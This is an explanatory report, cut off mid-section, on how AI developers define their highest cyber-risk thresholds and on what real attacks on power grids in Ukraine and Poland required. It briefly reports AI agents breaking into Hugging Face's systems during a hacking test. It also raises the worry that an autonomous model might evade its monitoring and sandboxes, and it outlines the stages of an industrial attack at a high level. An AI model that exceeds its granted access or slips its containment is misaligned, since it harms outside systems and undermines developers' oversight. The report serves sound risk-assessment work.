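# Critical cyber capability in an AI developer's threat model: attacks on power grids, water systems and financial networks

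## What the threat model covers and how an assessor works through it

On 3 September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its first model at the Critical level of cybersecurity capability. Critical is the higher of two cyber thresholds in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which the company uses to judge how dangerous a model is and which protections it needs. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the label means that Astra, with the right tools and access, can find unknown security flaws and develop ways to use them against many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

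This is a finding about software. It matters outside computer security because software runs power grids, water works and payment networks, and a developer has to explain how skill with software could turn into damage to those services. Such an explanation is a threat model: an account of who could cause which harm with a model, by what route, and what would stop them. The threat model in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the technical document published with the release, covers three catastrophic scenarios:

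- a "wormable" exploit, meaning an attack program that spreads from machine to machine by itself, against a widely deployed system;
- disruption of industrial control systems or other critical infrastructure, the services whose failure would endanger life or the economy;
- a major intrusion into international financial systems, with consequences in the billions of dollars.

### How a safety framework works

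A safety framework is a developer's published rules for which safeguards a model requires, based on its measured abilities. The developer uses a threat model to set a capability threshold, a described level of ability at which specific safeguards are required. Tests then give evidence on whether a model has reached the threshold. If it has, the developer puts the safeguards in place, checks them, and decides whether to proceed with the model.

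OpenAI applies this process to an area of capability only if it meets five criteria. The capability must have a plausible causal path to severe harm, and it must be measurable. The harm must be severe, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people dying or suffering grave injury, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. The outcome must be new, meaning that it could not have been achieved at that scale, by those attackers or at that cost with the tools available around 2021. Finally, the harm must be immediate or impossible to remedy. Cybersecurity is one of three areas that OpenAI tracks on these grounds, along with biological and chemical weapons and AI self-improvement.

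The two thresholds require safeguards at different stages. A model at the lower one, High, significantly increases existing dangers, and OpenAI must have safeguards against misuse ready before it releases the model. A model at Critical creates a new kind of threat with no ready precedent, so it needs safeguards while it is still in development, whether or not the company plans to sell it.

Testing comes in two forms. Automated tests have pass marks, fixed in advance, that suggest a model may have reached a threshold. "Deep dives", such as attacks by human experts or studies by outside evaluators, check whether the automated results are valid. Staff compile the automated results in a Capabilities Report. A group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group then judges whether the model has reached the threshold, weighing all the available evidence, including how sound the tests were.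 A second document, the Safeguards Report, lists the ways severe harm could come about and the measures against each, and estimates the remaining risk. The group then makes a recommendation, and the chief executive or a delegate decides. A committee of the board can review the decision, and the board itself can reverse it. OpenAI's leadership can also decide without the group.

### The vocabulary of an attack

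A vulnerability is a flaw in a system that could let someone do something its owner did not allow. An exploit is a working method of using the flaw. Developing an exploit can be hard, because many flaws only crash a program, and turning a crash into reliable control of a machine takes skill. A zero-day is a flaw unknown to those who could fix it, so no patch exists. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's glossary entry *zero day attack* covers flaws in hardware and firmware as well as software. Attackers can also use known flaws against anyone who has not installed the patch.

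A hardened target is a system with strong, current defences. Developers' thresholds rely heavily on the term, but it has no agreed measure. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, finds limited consensus on best practice in security. A fully patched web browser and a well-run bank network may both count as hardened, yet breaking into them takes different skills.

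Office computers, mail servers and databases are information technology (IT). Operational technology (OT) consists of the computers and devices that monitor or move physical equipment. NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology Security* (2023) counts building automation, transport systems and door-access systems as OT, along with industrial control systems (ICS), which run a plant or network such as a substation or a water works. According to the guide, all critical infrastructures contain OT. An attack on a grid or a water system does harm mainly through OT. An attack on a financial network mostly stays within IT, where it falsifies records, halts payments or steals money.

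An end-to-end attack runs from first access to final effect. Security specialists call the sequence of steps an attacker must complete a "kill chain". To test safely how far a model gets along this chain, evaluators use a cyber range, a simulated network built for practising or testing attacks and defence. A range is more realistic than a single puzzle, but the Frontier Model Forum warns that it may lack the defenders that real networks often have.

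The last basic term, uplift, is how much a model adds to what an attacker could do without it. An attacker who already has a skill gains little from a model that explains it, while a beginner may gain a great deal. For each of its three scenarios, OpenAI asks whether Astra reduces the expertise, time, cost or operational effort needed to discover flaws, build reliable exploits, chain the steps together and keep an intrusion going. It asks this about both well-resourced attackers and smaller operations.

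Most developers' frameworks concentrate on low-skilled attackers, as the Frontier Model Forum observes, and generally set no thresholds for the expert, well-funded groups that could do the greatest damage. The Forum also leaves open how to count uplift that is small for each attacker but reaches thousands of them. Such uplift could overwhelm defenders without giving any single attacker the means to black out a region, so an assessor has to say which of these two dangers a scenario describes.

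### Two routes to harm

An attack can come from misuse, in which a person directs the model to attack, or from unauthorised action, in which the model attacks without being asked. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the notice in which the company first placed Astra at Critical, requires the company's safeguards to cover both during development as well as before release.

Misuse may not look like an attack while it is happening. A user can split the work into steps that are each permissible, spread them over several sessions, accounts and products, and combine the results elsewhere. A criminal can also take over a trusted security researcher's account. OpenAI therefore assesses misuse by looking at the whole operation or campaign rather than a single request.

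Unauthorised action covers cases in which a model gains substantial access that nobody granted, evades security controls, or acts against a live outside system without explicit permission from a trusted user. In one recorded case, OpenAI's agents compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while taking a hacking test called ExploitGym. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI paused some frontier training, including part of Astra's, for two weeks to strengthen its isolation and monitoring. The episode helps explain why the upper threshold applies before release, since the agents did the damage during a developer's own test.

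An assessor needs different evidence for each route. For misuse, the assessor asks who would want to attack, what they lack, and whether the model provides it. For unauthorised action, the assessor examines how the model itself behaves and how quickly its developer would notice and stop it. Both kinds of evidence are necessary because a model may overstep during honest work even if it refuses every criminal, and a criminal who phrases a request well may get help even from a model that never oversteps.

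### Capability, attack and harm

Public discussion of dangerous models often runs together three separate claims:

- **Capability** is what a model can do to software, for example find a zero-day in an operating system and write an exploit for it.
- **Attack** is what somebody could do to a physical or financial service with that ability.
- **Harm** is what would follow for people and the economy.

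Evidence for one of these does not establish the next. An exploit for an office computer gives an attacker control of that computer. To interrupt the power supply, the attacker must still reach the control network, understand what the equipment there does, and produce an effect that the operators cannot quickly undo. Even a successful interruption may last only an hour and injure nobody. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) makes the same distinction between a hazard (a model with offensive abilities), an event (a cyberattack) and a consequence (compromised infrastructure). The hazard may never lead to harm, since defenders can use the same abilities to find and repair flaws. Protection is possible at each point, through limits on the model, better defences at the target, and measures that contain the damage after an attack.

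The distinction also has an arithmetical form. In Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, risk is a product of three terms:

risk = (how often attacks begin) × (chance that the whole sequence succeeds) × (harm from a success)

The first term is the number of attackers multiplied by the number of attempts each makes in a year. The second term depends on every step the attack requires.

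Suppose, using invented numbers, that an attack has five steps and that, if the earlier steps have succeeded, the chance of completing each one is 10, 50, 50, 20 and 50 per cent. The whole attack then succeeds once in 400 attempts. A model that raises the chance of completing the first step, the exploit, from 10 to 90 per cent makes success nine times as likely, yet about 98 attempts in 100 still fail. If the model also reduces the effort per attempt so much that attackers launch ten times as many, the expected number of successful attacks rises ninetyfold. A large gain in capability can therefore greatly increase the total risk even if most attacks still fail. Which effect dominates depends on facts about attackers and targets that no test of the model provides.

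The number of attackers can change as well. Hobby hackers generally cannot attack critical infrastructure, according to *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), the companion study that applies this method to cyberattacks. The study pairs some of its scenarios to explore whether AI lets attackers take on larger and better-defended targets. For unauthorised action, the first term has to mean how often a model doing ordinary work begins an attack that nobody requested.

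Developers could place a threshold at any point along this line. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes four kinds. A compute threshold counts the processing power used in training, which is easy to measure but a poor guide to danger. A capability threshold describes an ability. An outcome threshold describes a particular scenario and the model's contribution to it. A risk threshold sets a limit on likelihood or severity, which decision-makers most want to know but which is the hardest to estimate reliably. Capability thresholds are the most common in cybersecurity. OpenAI's Critical threshold is one, and it refers to hardened systems but specifies no sector or amount of damage. Murray and colleagues object that frameworks built in this way measure only the source of the risk. The objection is fair, and a capability threshold cannot replace the rest of the argument about risk. Capability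 thresholds are still useful, because a developer can test an ability before anybody has misused it and there is still little data on actual harm from AI-assisted attacks.

In OpenAI's documents, an attack can fit a threat scenario without reaching the threshold for severe harm. The financial scenario in Astra's threat model involves "multibillion-dollar consequences", whereas severe harm in the framework begins at hundreds of billions. A theft of five billion dollars would fit the scenario but fall far below that threshold. The documents don't contradict each other, because the company says its protections also address lesser harms, but an assessor should ask which level of damage each scenario is meant to reach.

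### The assessor's steps

A person writing or judging the top tier of a framework can work through seven steps, each with a question to answer.

1. **Word the threshold.** What level of ability would open a new route to severe harm, and would two assessors with the same evidence agree on whether a model has reached it?
2. **Establish what an attack demands.** For a grid, a water system and a financial network, what must an attacker know, obtain and do at each stage, and which stages have stopped or slowed real attackers?
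3. **Test the model on hardened software.** Can it find unknown flaws and turn them into working exploits by itself?
4. **Test the model on a whole attack.** Can it get from first access to final effect, in an environment that resembles the real target and its defenders?
5. **Estimate the harm.** How often would attacks begin, how often would they succeed and how much damage would they do, with the model and without it?
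6. **Decide on safeguards, development and release.** What blocks each route to harm, how well does it hold under attack, and is the remaining risk acceptable?
7. **Have the judgement checked from outside.** Would competent people with no stake in the release, given the model and the evidence, come to the same conclusion?

An assessor works out what an attack requires before choosing tests, because starting with whatever tests are available tends to lead assessors to treat what those tests cover as the danger. The Frontier Model Forum advises developers to work backwards from the worst outcomes by studying precedents such as the destructive NotPetya malware, writing scenarios that specify the attacker, the technique and the estimated impact, and then looking for bottlenecks, the steps that most hinder an attacker. These bottlenecks are the steps worth testing. If the obstacle to attacking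 a water system is knowledge of the plant, a high score on browser exploits is little evidence that a model could help an attacker overcome it.

Step 5 also needs a baseline. Murray and colleagues estimate the risk from attackers who make little or no use of AI before they ask experts how a test result would change each term. Without this baseline, an assessor may attribute to a model damage that attackers could have done without it. Converting test results into risk estimates is still the least settled part of the method, and Frontier Model Forum lists it among the field's open questions.

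The steps are numbered in order of reasoning, but in practice they can overlap or be repeated. OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, because better tools and prompts may later draw out more. A new tool can therefore be a reason to repeat steps 3 and 4. Safeguards can also begin before the assessment is final. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026), OpenAI reported only that it could not rule out Critical ability in Astra, but it had already begun to tighten its security controls and pause internal Astra work that did not meet them.

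## How developers word their highest cyber threshold

OpenAI defines both of its cyber thresholds by what a model can do to software and computer networks. Neither definition mentions power grids, water systems or banks, which appear instead in the company's reasons for setting the thresholds and in the scenarios it uses to design safeguards. Anyone worried about infrastructure therefore needs to know which part of the Critical definition a model has met and what that part covers.

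### High and Critical

OpenAI's current wording comes from version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, published in April 2025. A model counts as High if it removes "existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". It could do this by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened" targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities. OpenAI introduces these two routes with the word "including", so a model might reach High in some other way.

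The main danger OpenAI expects at its High threshold is that automation will multiply existing kinds of attacks, which could upset the balance between attackers and defenders. It is also concerned that a High model able to work unsupervised for long periods might get around the monitoring and the sandboxes (isolated environments for running a model) meant to contain it. OpenAI could then lose its ability to track all the other risks as well.

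Critical has two conditions, and a model needs to meet only one of them:

- **The exploit condition.** Without human intervention, a model equipped with tools can find and develop "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" for "many hardened real-world critical systems".
- **The attack condition.** Given only "a high level desired goal", the model can plan and carry out "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets".

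OpenAI repeats both conditions almost unchanged in the Astra system card and concludes that Astra meets the threshold, but it doesn't say which condition Astra met. Its summary of the finding closely follows the exploit condition. The hardened targets in its expert-led tests were also software, a browser and an operating-system kernel (the core program that controls a computer). So a developer can place a model at Critical without showing that it could get through a defended company network, let alone disrupt a power supply.

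### Reading the definition clause by clause

The threshold gives no number for "many". OpenAI's experts tested Astra on two kinds of software. OpenAI reports that Irregular, a company that evaluates the hacking abilities of AI models, found that Astra could also exploit unknown flaws affecting mobile phones and cloud databases. This range is enough if "many" means several important kinds of software, but not if it means most of the software that society depends on.

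"Hardened" is equally vague. High refers to reasonably hardened targets and Critical to hardened ones, with no scale to separate them. OpenAI describes the browser and the kernel that Astra broke as hardened, yet Irregular observed no successful attacks on what it called fully hardened targets. These findings are compatible because the testers used different targets, but the definition doesn't specify which standard of hardening should count.

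For infrastructure, the most important ambiguity is in "critical systems". The phrase could mean software that many other systems rely on, such as a browser or an operating system, or it could mean the systems that run critical infrastructure. OpenAI's tests fit the first reading. Under the second, a browser exploit would be indirect evidence at best, and an assessor would want results on the software of a substation or a payment network. "Real-world" is clearer because it excludes puzzles built only for testing.

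A "functional" exploit is one that works, as opposed to a proof of concept that only demonstrates a flaw. The phrase "of all severity levels" is most sensibly read as requiring that a model's abilities extend to the most severe flaws. Taken literally, it would exclude a model that found only the most dangerous flaws and missed the trivial ones.

"Without human intervention" still allows people to prepare the work. In the expert-led tests, OpenAI gave Astra a goal, the target's source code and common research tools. The experts supervised it for safety and checked its results, but were not allowed to contribute ideas or influence the direction of the research. In one borderline case, Astra's first browser exploit worked on a version that, as the experts later found, lacked some of the released product's protections. They asked Astra to adapt the exploit to the official release, and it succeeded.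 Most assessors would probably accept this as autonomous work because the experts supplied no technique, though a strict one could object that they noticed a problem with the target and set a new task. OpenAI's plainer summary, in which no person guides "each step", is looser than the threshold because it would allow guidance at some steps.

In the attack condition, a "high level desired goal" means that a person tells the model what to achieve and the model chooses the method, which must be novel. A model that flawlessly used a well-known method against a thousand companies would very likely be High, but it would not meet this condition however much damage it did. OpenAI singles out new kinds of operation because they are scarce and hard to predict, and so generally pose the most serious threat. That is a reasonable ground for concern about sophisticated attacks, but it fits infrastructure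 less well, because an old method may be enough if the target is weak.

Neither condition includes a success rate, a time limit or a budget. The word "can" covers both a model that develops an exploit once in a thousand expensive attempts and one that succeeds every time, though the two would pose very different dangers.

### How the wording has moved

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) had four levels, from Low to Critical, and its exploit condition covered "all software projects". No test could have shown that a model met that condition. The 2025 version instead covers many hardened critical systems, a condition that is easier to meet and to test. However, OpenAI's explanation of the risk beside the 2025 threshold still describes a model finding and using exploits for "all software", which is more than the condition now requires.

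OpenAI has also changed its definition of High. In 2023, High covered a model that could, without human intervention, produce proofs of concept for valuable exploits against hardened targets. OpenAI's example was an exploit that takes over a phone without any action by its owner. This is close to what now counts as Critical. The 2023 definition of High also covered a model that could carry out a whole operation if given a detailed strategy, whereas a Critical model would need only the goal. The 2025 definition of High no longer contains this distinction, which was useful because an evaluator can observe who made the plan.

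OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (December 2025) makes the boundary between High and Critical even less clear. It describes a High model as one that can either develop working zero-day exploits for remote use against well-defended systems or give meaningful help with complex, stealthy intrusions into companies or industry "aimed at real-world effects". The first condition differs from the exploit condition for Critical mainly in how many systems the model can break and whether it needs a person's help. The second includes industrial targets at the lower threshold, though the model only has to assist. Comparing ratings from different years therefore requires checking which wording was in force.

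### Where power, water and finance enter

OpenAI first mentions infrastructure when it explains what could go wrong if a model reaches Critical. It warns that a single actor could cause a catastrophe by "hacking military or industrial systems", or by attacking OpenAI itself. Industrial systems include power and water, but the passage doesn't mention financial networks. The passage explains the reason for the threshold, so an evaluator can call a model Critical without showing that it can attack industrial systems.

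The five criteria for tracking a risk (plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and immediate or irremediable) offer another way to bring infrastructure in. OpenAI, which drew partly on Meta's framework for them, applies them to cybersecurity as a whole. One plausible route to severe harm is enough to qualify the entire area, so the criteria don't establish that a grid, a water system and a bank are each at risk. An assessor can still apply them to each service, and the results are uneven:

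- **Net new.** Hackers cut off electricity in parts of Ukraine in 2015, so a blackout caused by hacking is not new in itself. One could still meet the criterion if AI made it larger, cheaper or possible for less skilled attackers.
- **Measurable.** Tests have to track the potential for severe harm closely. Exploit tests do this well for a worm. For a grid they cover only the software part of the attack.
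- **Immediate or irremediable.** People notice at once when the power or water stops. A bank may be able to reverse a false payment, so a theft meets this criterion less clearly than a blackout.

The Astra system card covers this threshold most specifically. In it, OpenAI first gives its misuse safeguards a general task that mirrors the two Critical conditions, then lists the three catastrophic scenarios the safeguards must cover. Each scenario relates differently to the threshold.

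The wormable exploit is close to the exploit condition, since a zero-day in common software is much of what an attacker would need. The disruption of critical infrastructure is furthest from the threshold, because neither condition tests knowledge of the equipment being disrupted. This scenario includes power and water, though the card mentions neither. The multibillion-dollar financial intrusion would require an attacker to get into the system and then turn that access into a loss. Meeting the exploit condition is therefore strong evidence for the worm scenario and much weaker evidence for the other two.

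OpenAI's handling of biological weapons shows that more detail is possible. Its biological thresholds specify whom the model helps, a "novice" at High and an expert at Critical. To prepare its High safeguards, OpenAI wrote three representative scenarios, each with its own pathogen and attacker, and asked selected outsiders for feedback on them. Its published cyber scenarios are one line each and don't describe the attacker or the steps of the attack. OpenAI leaves some details out of the public card because they could help attackers. That is a fair reason, but as a result outside readers can't tell whether the company has worked through an attack on a power grid from start to finish. The Frontier Model Forum advises developers to set out the tools, skills and resources that an attack would require, for attackers ranging from novices to the most advanced groups. A developer could publish an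 outline of these without giving away a method.

### What other developers have written

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey by the AI evaluation organisation METR, lists twelve developers with published policies, including Microsoft, Amazon and xAI. The list includes companies from South Korea, Canada and the United Arab Emirates, but none from China. Among the leading developers, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic have policies that differ from OpenAI's.

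Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has only one cyber tier, "Cyber uplift level 1". A model reaches it when it provides enough help with high-impact cyberattacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. The model doesn't have to act alone, and the definition doesn't specify a target. It doesn't specify an attacker either, although the company's equivalent level for biological and other weapons of mass destruction refers to people with low to medium resources.

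The cyber level is in the misuse part of the framework. Google DeepMind covers models that act against their developer's wishes in a separate part, so a model that began an attack by itself would come under different rules. Before releasing a model that reaches the cyber level externally, the company must judge the remaining risk acceptable, supported by a safety case, which is a structured argument that the model is safe enough. Google DeepMind does not require these measures for internal use or further development. It recommends a moderate level of security against theft of the model. It accepts that well-resourced states might want to steal such a model, but expects automated defence and society's adaptation to limit the damage, and considers stricter security not worth the harm to innovation.

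Meta also starts from outcomes. Under its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, the company first identifies threat scenarios that could end in catastrophe, then sets thresholds by whether a model would "substantially contribute" to carrying one out. Under the earlier *Frontier AI Framework (Version 1.1)*, a model had to "uniquely enable" a scenario. That test was much harder to meet, because if two companies had equally dangerous models, each could have argued that its own was not unique. The earlier text also committed Meta to stop developing a model whose critical risk it could not mitigate, while the corresponding sentence now refers to a table of measures. Meta announced the new framework on 8 April 2026 in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI*, together with a safety report on its Muse Spark model.

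Anthropic's main safety policy, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), has no cyber threshold. Its four thresholds concern known chemical and biological weapons, new ones, misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research. Anthropic gives no specific reason for leaving cyber out, but says generally that it wants to keep the policy focused on the catastrophic risks it prioritises most. It uses "catastrophic" for harms such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems. The company may think cyberattacks fall below that bar, but it does not say so. The threshold for misaligned systems covers part of the danger from unauthorised action, since it applies to AI sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe more likely.

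Anthropic deals with cyberattacks in a second document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, which it wrote to meet SB 53, California's transparency law for AI developers. Anthropic says this framework has a tiered system for evaluating abilities in several areas of risk, including cyber offence. Unlike the Responsible Scaling Policy, which is voluntary, the compliance framework exists to satisfy regulators.

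This division is hard to reconcile with what Anthropic asks of governments. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* lists cyber risk among four catastrophic risks that the law should address, and mentions hospitals and the energy grid as infrastructure that needs protection. In practice, Anthropic does take precautions. It gives direct access to its Mythos 5.1 model only to people and organisations it has vetted, and it tested that model under both documents. But its voluntary policy contains no advance commitment about what level of hacking ability would require stronger safeguards.

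| Developer | Top cyber tier | Named targets | Autonomy required | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Critical: zero-day exploits for many hardened systems, or a novel attack carried out from a goal alone | "Critical systems", with no sector given | Yes, in both conditions | Safeguards during development, which must halt until OpenAI has specified them |
| Google DeepMind | Cyber uplift level 1: enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm at severe scale | None | No | Safety case and acceptable remaining risk before external release |
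| Meta | Critical: substantial contribution to a scenario that could end in catastrophe | Set by the scenario | Set by the scenario | Listed measures if Meta cannot mitigate the risk |
| Anthropic | None in the Responsible Scaling Policy; separate cyber tiers in the compliance framework | None in the policy | None in the policy | No cyber trigger in the policy |

### Defining a threshold by ability or by outcome

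OpenAI defines its Critical threshold by what a model can do, while Google DeepMind and Meta define theirs by outcome, even though Google DeepMind calls its levels "capability levels". Each type of definition excludes some cases that the other covers.

An ability threshold lets evaluators reach a finding by testing only the model, without guessing how many criminals will use it or how quickly a utility will recover. The same finding applies to misuse and to unauthorised action, since a model that can break hardened software could do so whether or not someone told it to. A developer eager to release a model would also find it harder to dispute an exploit that worked than to justify a lower estimate of harm.

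The approach works best when the ability is defined by a number. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template written for an imaginary developer, includes a tier for models that can carry out damaging cyberattacks by themselves at no more than the cost of human experts. A model reaches the tier when it solves, half of the time, hacking challenges that would take a typical expert eight hours. Two assessors using the same challenges should reach the same answer. But such numbers may not stay useful for long. OpenAI has already retired two sets of tests that it used for its High threshold, because models were solving nearly all of them. METR also expects a model at this tier to enable significant damage to critical infrastructure, but the hacking challenges don't test this directly.

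Outcome thresholds are appealing because they describe what people want to prevent. They can cover a model that never acts alone but helps thousands of people attack weak targets. They can also take account of knowledge about industrial equipment, which an exploit test doesn't measure. And they can shift as defences improve, so that a developer doesn't have to treat a model as dangerous after everyone has repaired the flaws it could exploit. However, somebody has to estimate the harm. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026), a study from the University of California, Berkeley, does this with Bayesian networks, which are diagrams that combine the probabilities of linked events. Its case study is phishing, the use of deceptive messages to trick people, which is common enough to provide plenty of data. Estimates for attacks on power grids will be much less reliable because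 successful attacks are rare.

The wording of an outcome threshold can be ambiguous. Google DeepMind's phrase "additional expected harm at severe scale" might mean that the increase in expected harm, in the statistical sense of an average, must itself be severe, or that a severe event must become more likely. Suppose that a model raises the yearly chance of a cyberattack costing $200 billion from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent. Expected harm rises by $200 million a year (0.1 per cent of $200 billion), which is probably far too little to meet the threshold under the first reading. The model could still meet it under the second, because the chance of a severe event has doubled.

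A hypothetical model shows how far the frameworks can diverge. Without any help, it finds unknown flaws in a dozen fully patched browsers, phones and servers and writes working exploits for them. It knows little about industrial equipment, and in trials on simulated company networks, defenders catch it soon after it gets in. Under OpenAI's framework, the model is Critical because it meets the exploit condition, which is enough on its own. OpenAI would need safeguards while still developing it. Under Google DeepMind's framework, on the first reading of "expected harm", the model falls short of the only cyber tier, so the company could release it without that tier's measures.

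A different hypothetical model cannot break hardened software, but it guides criminals through attacks on poorly defended utilities and explains the equipment they find there. Many more of these attacks succeed as a result, and the estimated harm is severe. This model meets neither of OpenAI's conditions for Critical, because people take part at every stage and the targets are not hardened. It would probably be rated High under OpenAI's framework, but it reaches the top tier of Google DeepMind's.

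Ability is a better trigger than outcome for a company that has to decide about safeguards before a model leaves the laboratory. But an ability trigger would miss cases like the second version of the invented model, so a drafter should add an outcome condition as an alternative. A drafter can also easily fix much of the vagueness in OpenAI's wording by listing the kinds of software that count, the protections that must be switched on, the success rate and budget, and the help that people may give. Neither of OpenAI's conditions for Critical requires a model to be able to disrupt an industrial control system, so infrastructure needs its own condition. It could be that the model can, without specialist help, cause a lasting disruption in a realistic replica of a plant's control system.

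## What an attack on a power grid requires

Investigators have published detailed accounts of four cyber campaigns against electricity supplies, three in Ukraine (2015, 2016 and 2022) and one in Poland (December 2025). The Ukrainian attacks coincided with blackouts lasting less than a day, though the cause of the 2022 outage is disputed. No publicly known cyberattack has blacked out a region for days or weeks, so assessors have to infer what such an attack would require from attacks with much smaller effects.

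### Two stages of an industrial attack

Many specialists describe these attacks with a model from *The Industrial Control System Cyber Kill Chain* (Assante and Lee, 2015), which adapts an earlier model of attacks on office networks. The newer model's main idea is that breaking into a utility and disrupting its equipment are separate projects.

The first stage is an intrusion. The attackers study the target, find a way in, set up a means of controlling machines remotely, explore the network and steal information. This is much like espionage, and many intruders never go further. Office networks are useful even to attackers who want to disrupt machinery, because they often hold documents about the plant and its engineering. The stage ends when the attackers can reach the control system. They can skip much of this stage if the owner has connected that system directly to the internet.

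In the second stage, the attackers develop a way to affect one installation, test it on similar equipment, and deliver it. Engineers design each control system around the process it runs, so the attackers must understand the process and its safety systems before they can cause a predictable effect. They do most of this work on their own computers, where the target cannot see it, and it can take a long time. Assante and Lee also rank the possible effects by difficulty. Interrupting a process is much easier than making it behave in a chosen way, and keeping the ability to strike again is harder still.

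An intruder can also cause an interruption by accident, since some industrial devices are so sensitive that exploring the network may disrupt them. Assante and Lee had government spies in mind, but the warning applies equally to an AI model, which could stop equipment unintentionally while exploring a control network without authorisation. Such an accident would probably stay local, because a wide and lasting blackout requires deliberate work.

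### The attacks in Ukraine

On 23 December 2015, attackers cut power to about 225,000 customers of three Ukrainian regional distribution companies, which carry electricity from the high-voltage network to homes and businesses. The attacks began within 30 minutes of each other, according to *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*, an alert based on interviews with company staff and published by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. SecurityWeek reported that the outages lasted up to six hours. The US government later attributed the attacks to the Russian state.

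The fullest public account is *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), by SANS, a security training institute, and E-ISAC, the North American electricity industry's centre for sharing threat information. The attackers got in through deceptive emails and stolen passwords more than six months before the blackout. The investigators found no exploit code. The attackers caused the outage by remotely operating the control software of three power companies, although early press reports blamed malware. Each company used a different control system, so the attackers had to learn all three.

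The attackers also tried to slow the recovery by wiping computers and disabling communications equipment. Engineers switched to manual operation and restored power within hours, but the companies were still working with reduced control two months later. SANS and E-ISAC rated the impact on the power system as low, but noted that the companies would probably rate it as high or critical.

In December 2016, an attack shut down a single substation in northern Kyiv for about an hour. The substation was part of the transmission network, which moves large amounts of power over long distances, and the attackers used malware written specifically for grid equipment. *CRASHOVERRIDE* (2017), a report by the industrial security company Dragos, described the malware as a danger to grids elsewhere. Dragos later concluded that the blackout was meant only as a first step. It argued that the attackers also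 tried to disable protective equipment and open the way to physical damage, but failed.

The 2022 case is the most contested. In *Sandworm Disrupts Power in Ukraine Using a Novel Attack Against Operational Technology*, Proska, Wolfram and colleagues (2023) describe the attack, which their company, Mandiant, investigated. Sandworm is a hacking group that US indictments link to Russian military intelligence. The group had entered the victim's network by June 2022 and may have had access to the control system for up to three months. Mandiant estimates that the group developed the industrial part of the attack in as little as two months. An unplanned outage followed on 10 October, as missiles struck infrastructure across Ukraine. The outage lasted less than a day, according to SC Magazine. Mandiant does not say how many customers lost power.

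Mandiant sees the short preparation as a sign that Russia's abilities are maturing. Maschmeyer (2024), in *Cyber Conflict and Subversion in the Russia-Ukraine War*, accepts that two months is a significant improvement but objects that the group was building on years of work against the same kind of control system. He also doubts the attack's effect. Victor Zhora, a senior Ukrainian cybersecurity official who helped investigate, told him it was unclear whether the cyberattack or the missile strikes had caused the outage. The case is good evidence that an experienced team can prepare an attack within months, but little evidence of how quickly a newcomer could do so or how much damage the attack did.

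### The attacks in Poland

On 29 December 2025, during snowstorms and low temperatures, attackers struck at least 30 Polish wind and solar farms and a heat and power plant that supplies heat to almost half a million customers. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026) by CERT Polska, the country's computer emergency team, calls the attacks purely destructive and compares them to arson. The wind and solar farms lost contact with the grid operators but kept generating electricity. At the heat and power plant, security software blocked a program meant to destroy data. Someone had been inside the plant's network as early as March, but CERT Polska could not confirm that it was the same attacker.

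The attackers got further at a smaller plant that heats the homes of about 50,000 people. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*, published in August 2026 after an investigation of more than three months, traces the intrusion to one of the wind farms. The attackers stopped a steam turbine and a water treatment system only 11 days after entering the plant's control network. Staff reset the affected controllers and reloaded backups, starting while the attackers were still in the network. No customer lost heat or electricity.

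Contractors were working at the plant that day, and its owner at first assumed they had made a mistake. CERT Polska investigated because it knew of the other attacks. Public records may therefore leave out some small attacks that looked like ordinary faults, although a long regional blackout would almost certainly be noticed.

| Attack | Customers who lost service | Duration | Known preparation | Recovery |
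|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, 2015 | About 225,000 | Up to 6 hours | More than 6 months inside | Manual operation; reduced control for at least 2 months |
| Ukraine, 2016 | No agreed count; one transmission substation | About an hour | Unclear, but included purpose-built malware | Manual operation |
| Ukraine, 2022 | No published count; cause disputed | Less than a day | About 4 months inside; industrial part in perhaps 2 | Hard to separate from repair of missile damage |
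| Poland, 2025: wind and solar farms | None | No loss of generation | At least 3 weeks at some sites | Operators had to restore remote contact |
| Poland, 2025: large heat and power plant | None | No interruption | Up to 9 months inside | Security software blocked the attack |
| Poland, 2025: smaller heat and power plant | None | Short stoppage at the plant | 11 days in the control network | Staff reloaded backups |

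### What separates hours from weeks

SANS and E-ISAC recommend measuring an outage by both its scale and its duration. By that measure, the 2015 attack caused at most 1.35 million customer-hours of lost power (225,000 customers for 6 hours). A blackout that affected ten million customers for a week would cause 1.68 billion, more than a thousand times as many. To cause a blackout that large, an attacker would have to affect far more of the grid and also keep it from recovering.

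**Reaching many sites at once.** The 2015 attackers disconnected at least 27 substations. SANS and E-ISAC judged that the attackers' greatest strength was patient reconnaissance and synchronised execution, rather than any tool they used. Attackers can automate the repeated steps, as attackers did in Poland, but coordination on this scale also takes labour and secrecy. In a peer-reviewed article in *International Security* (2021), Maschmeyer argues that every additional system an attacker enters raises the chance that some victim will notice.

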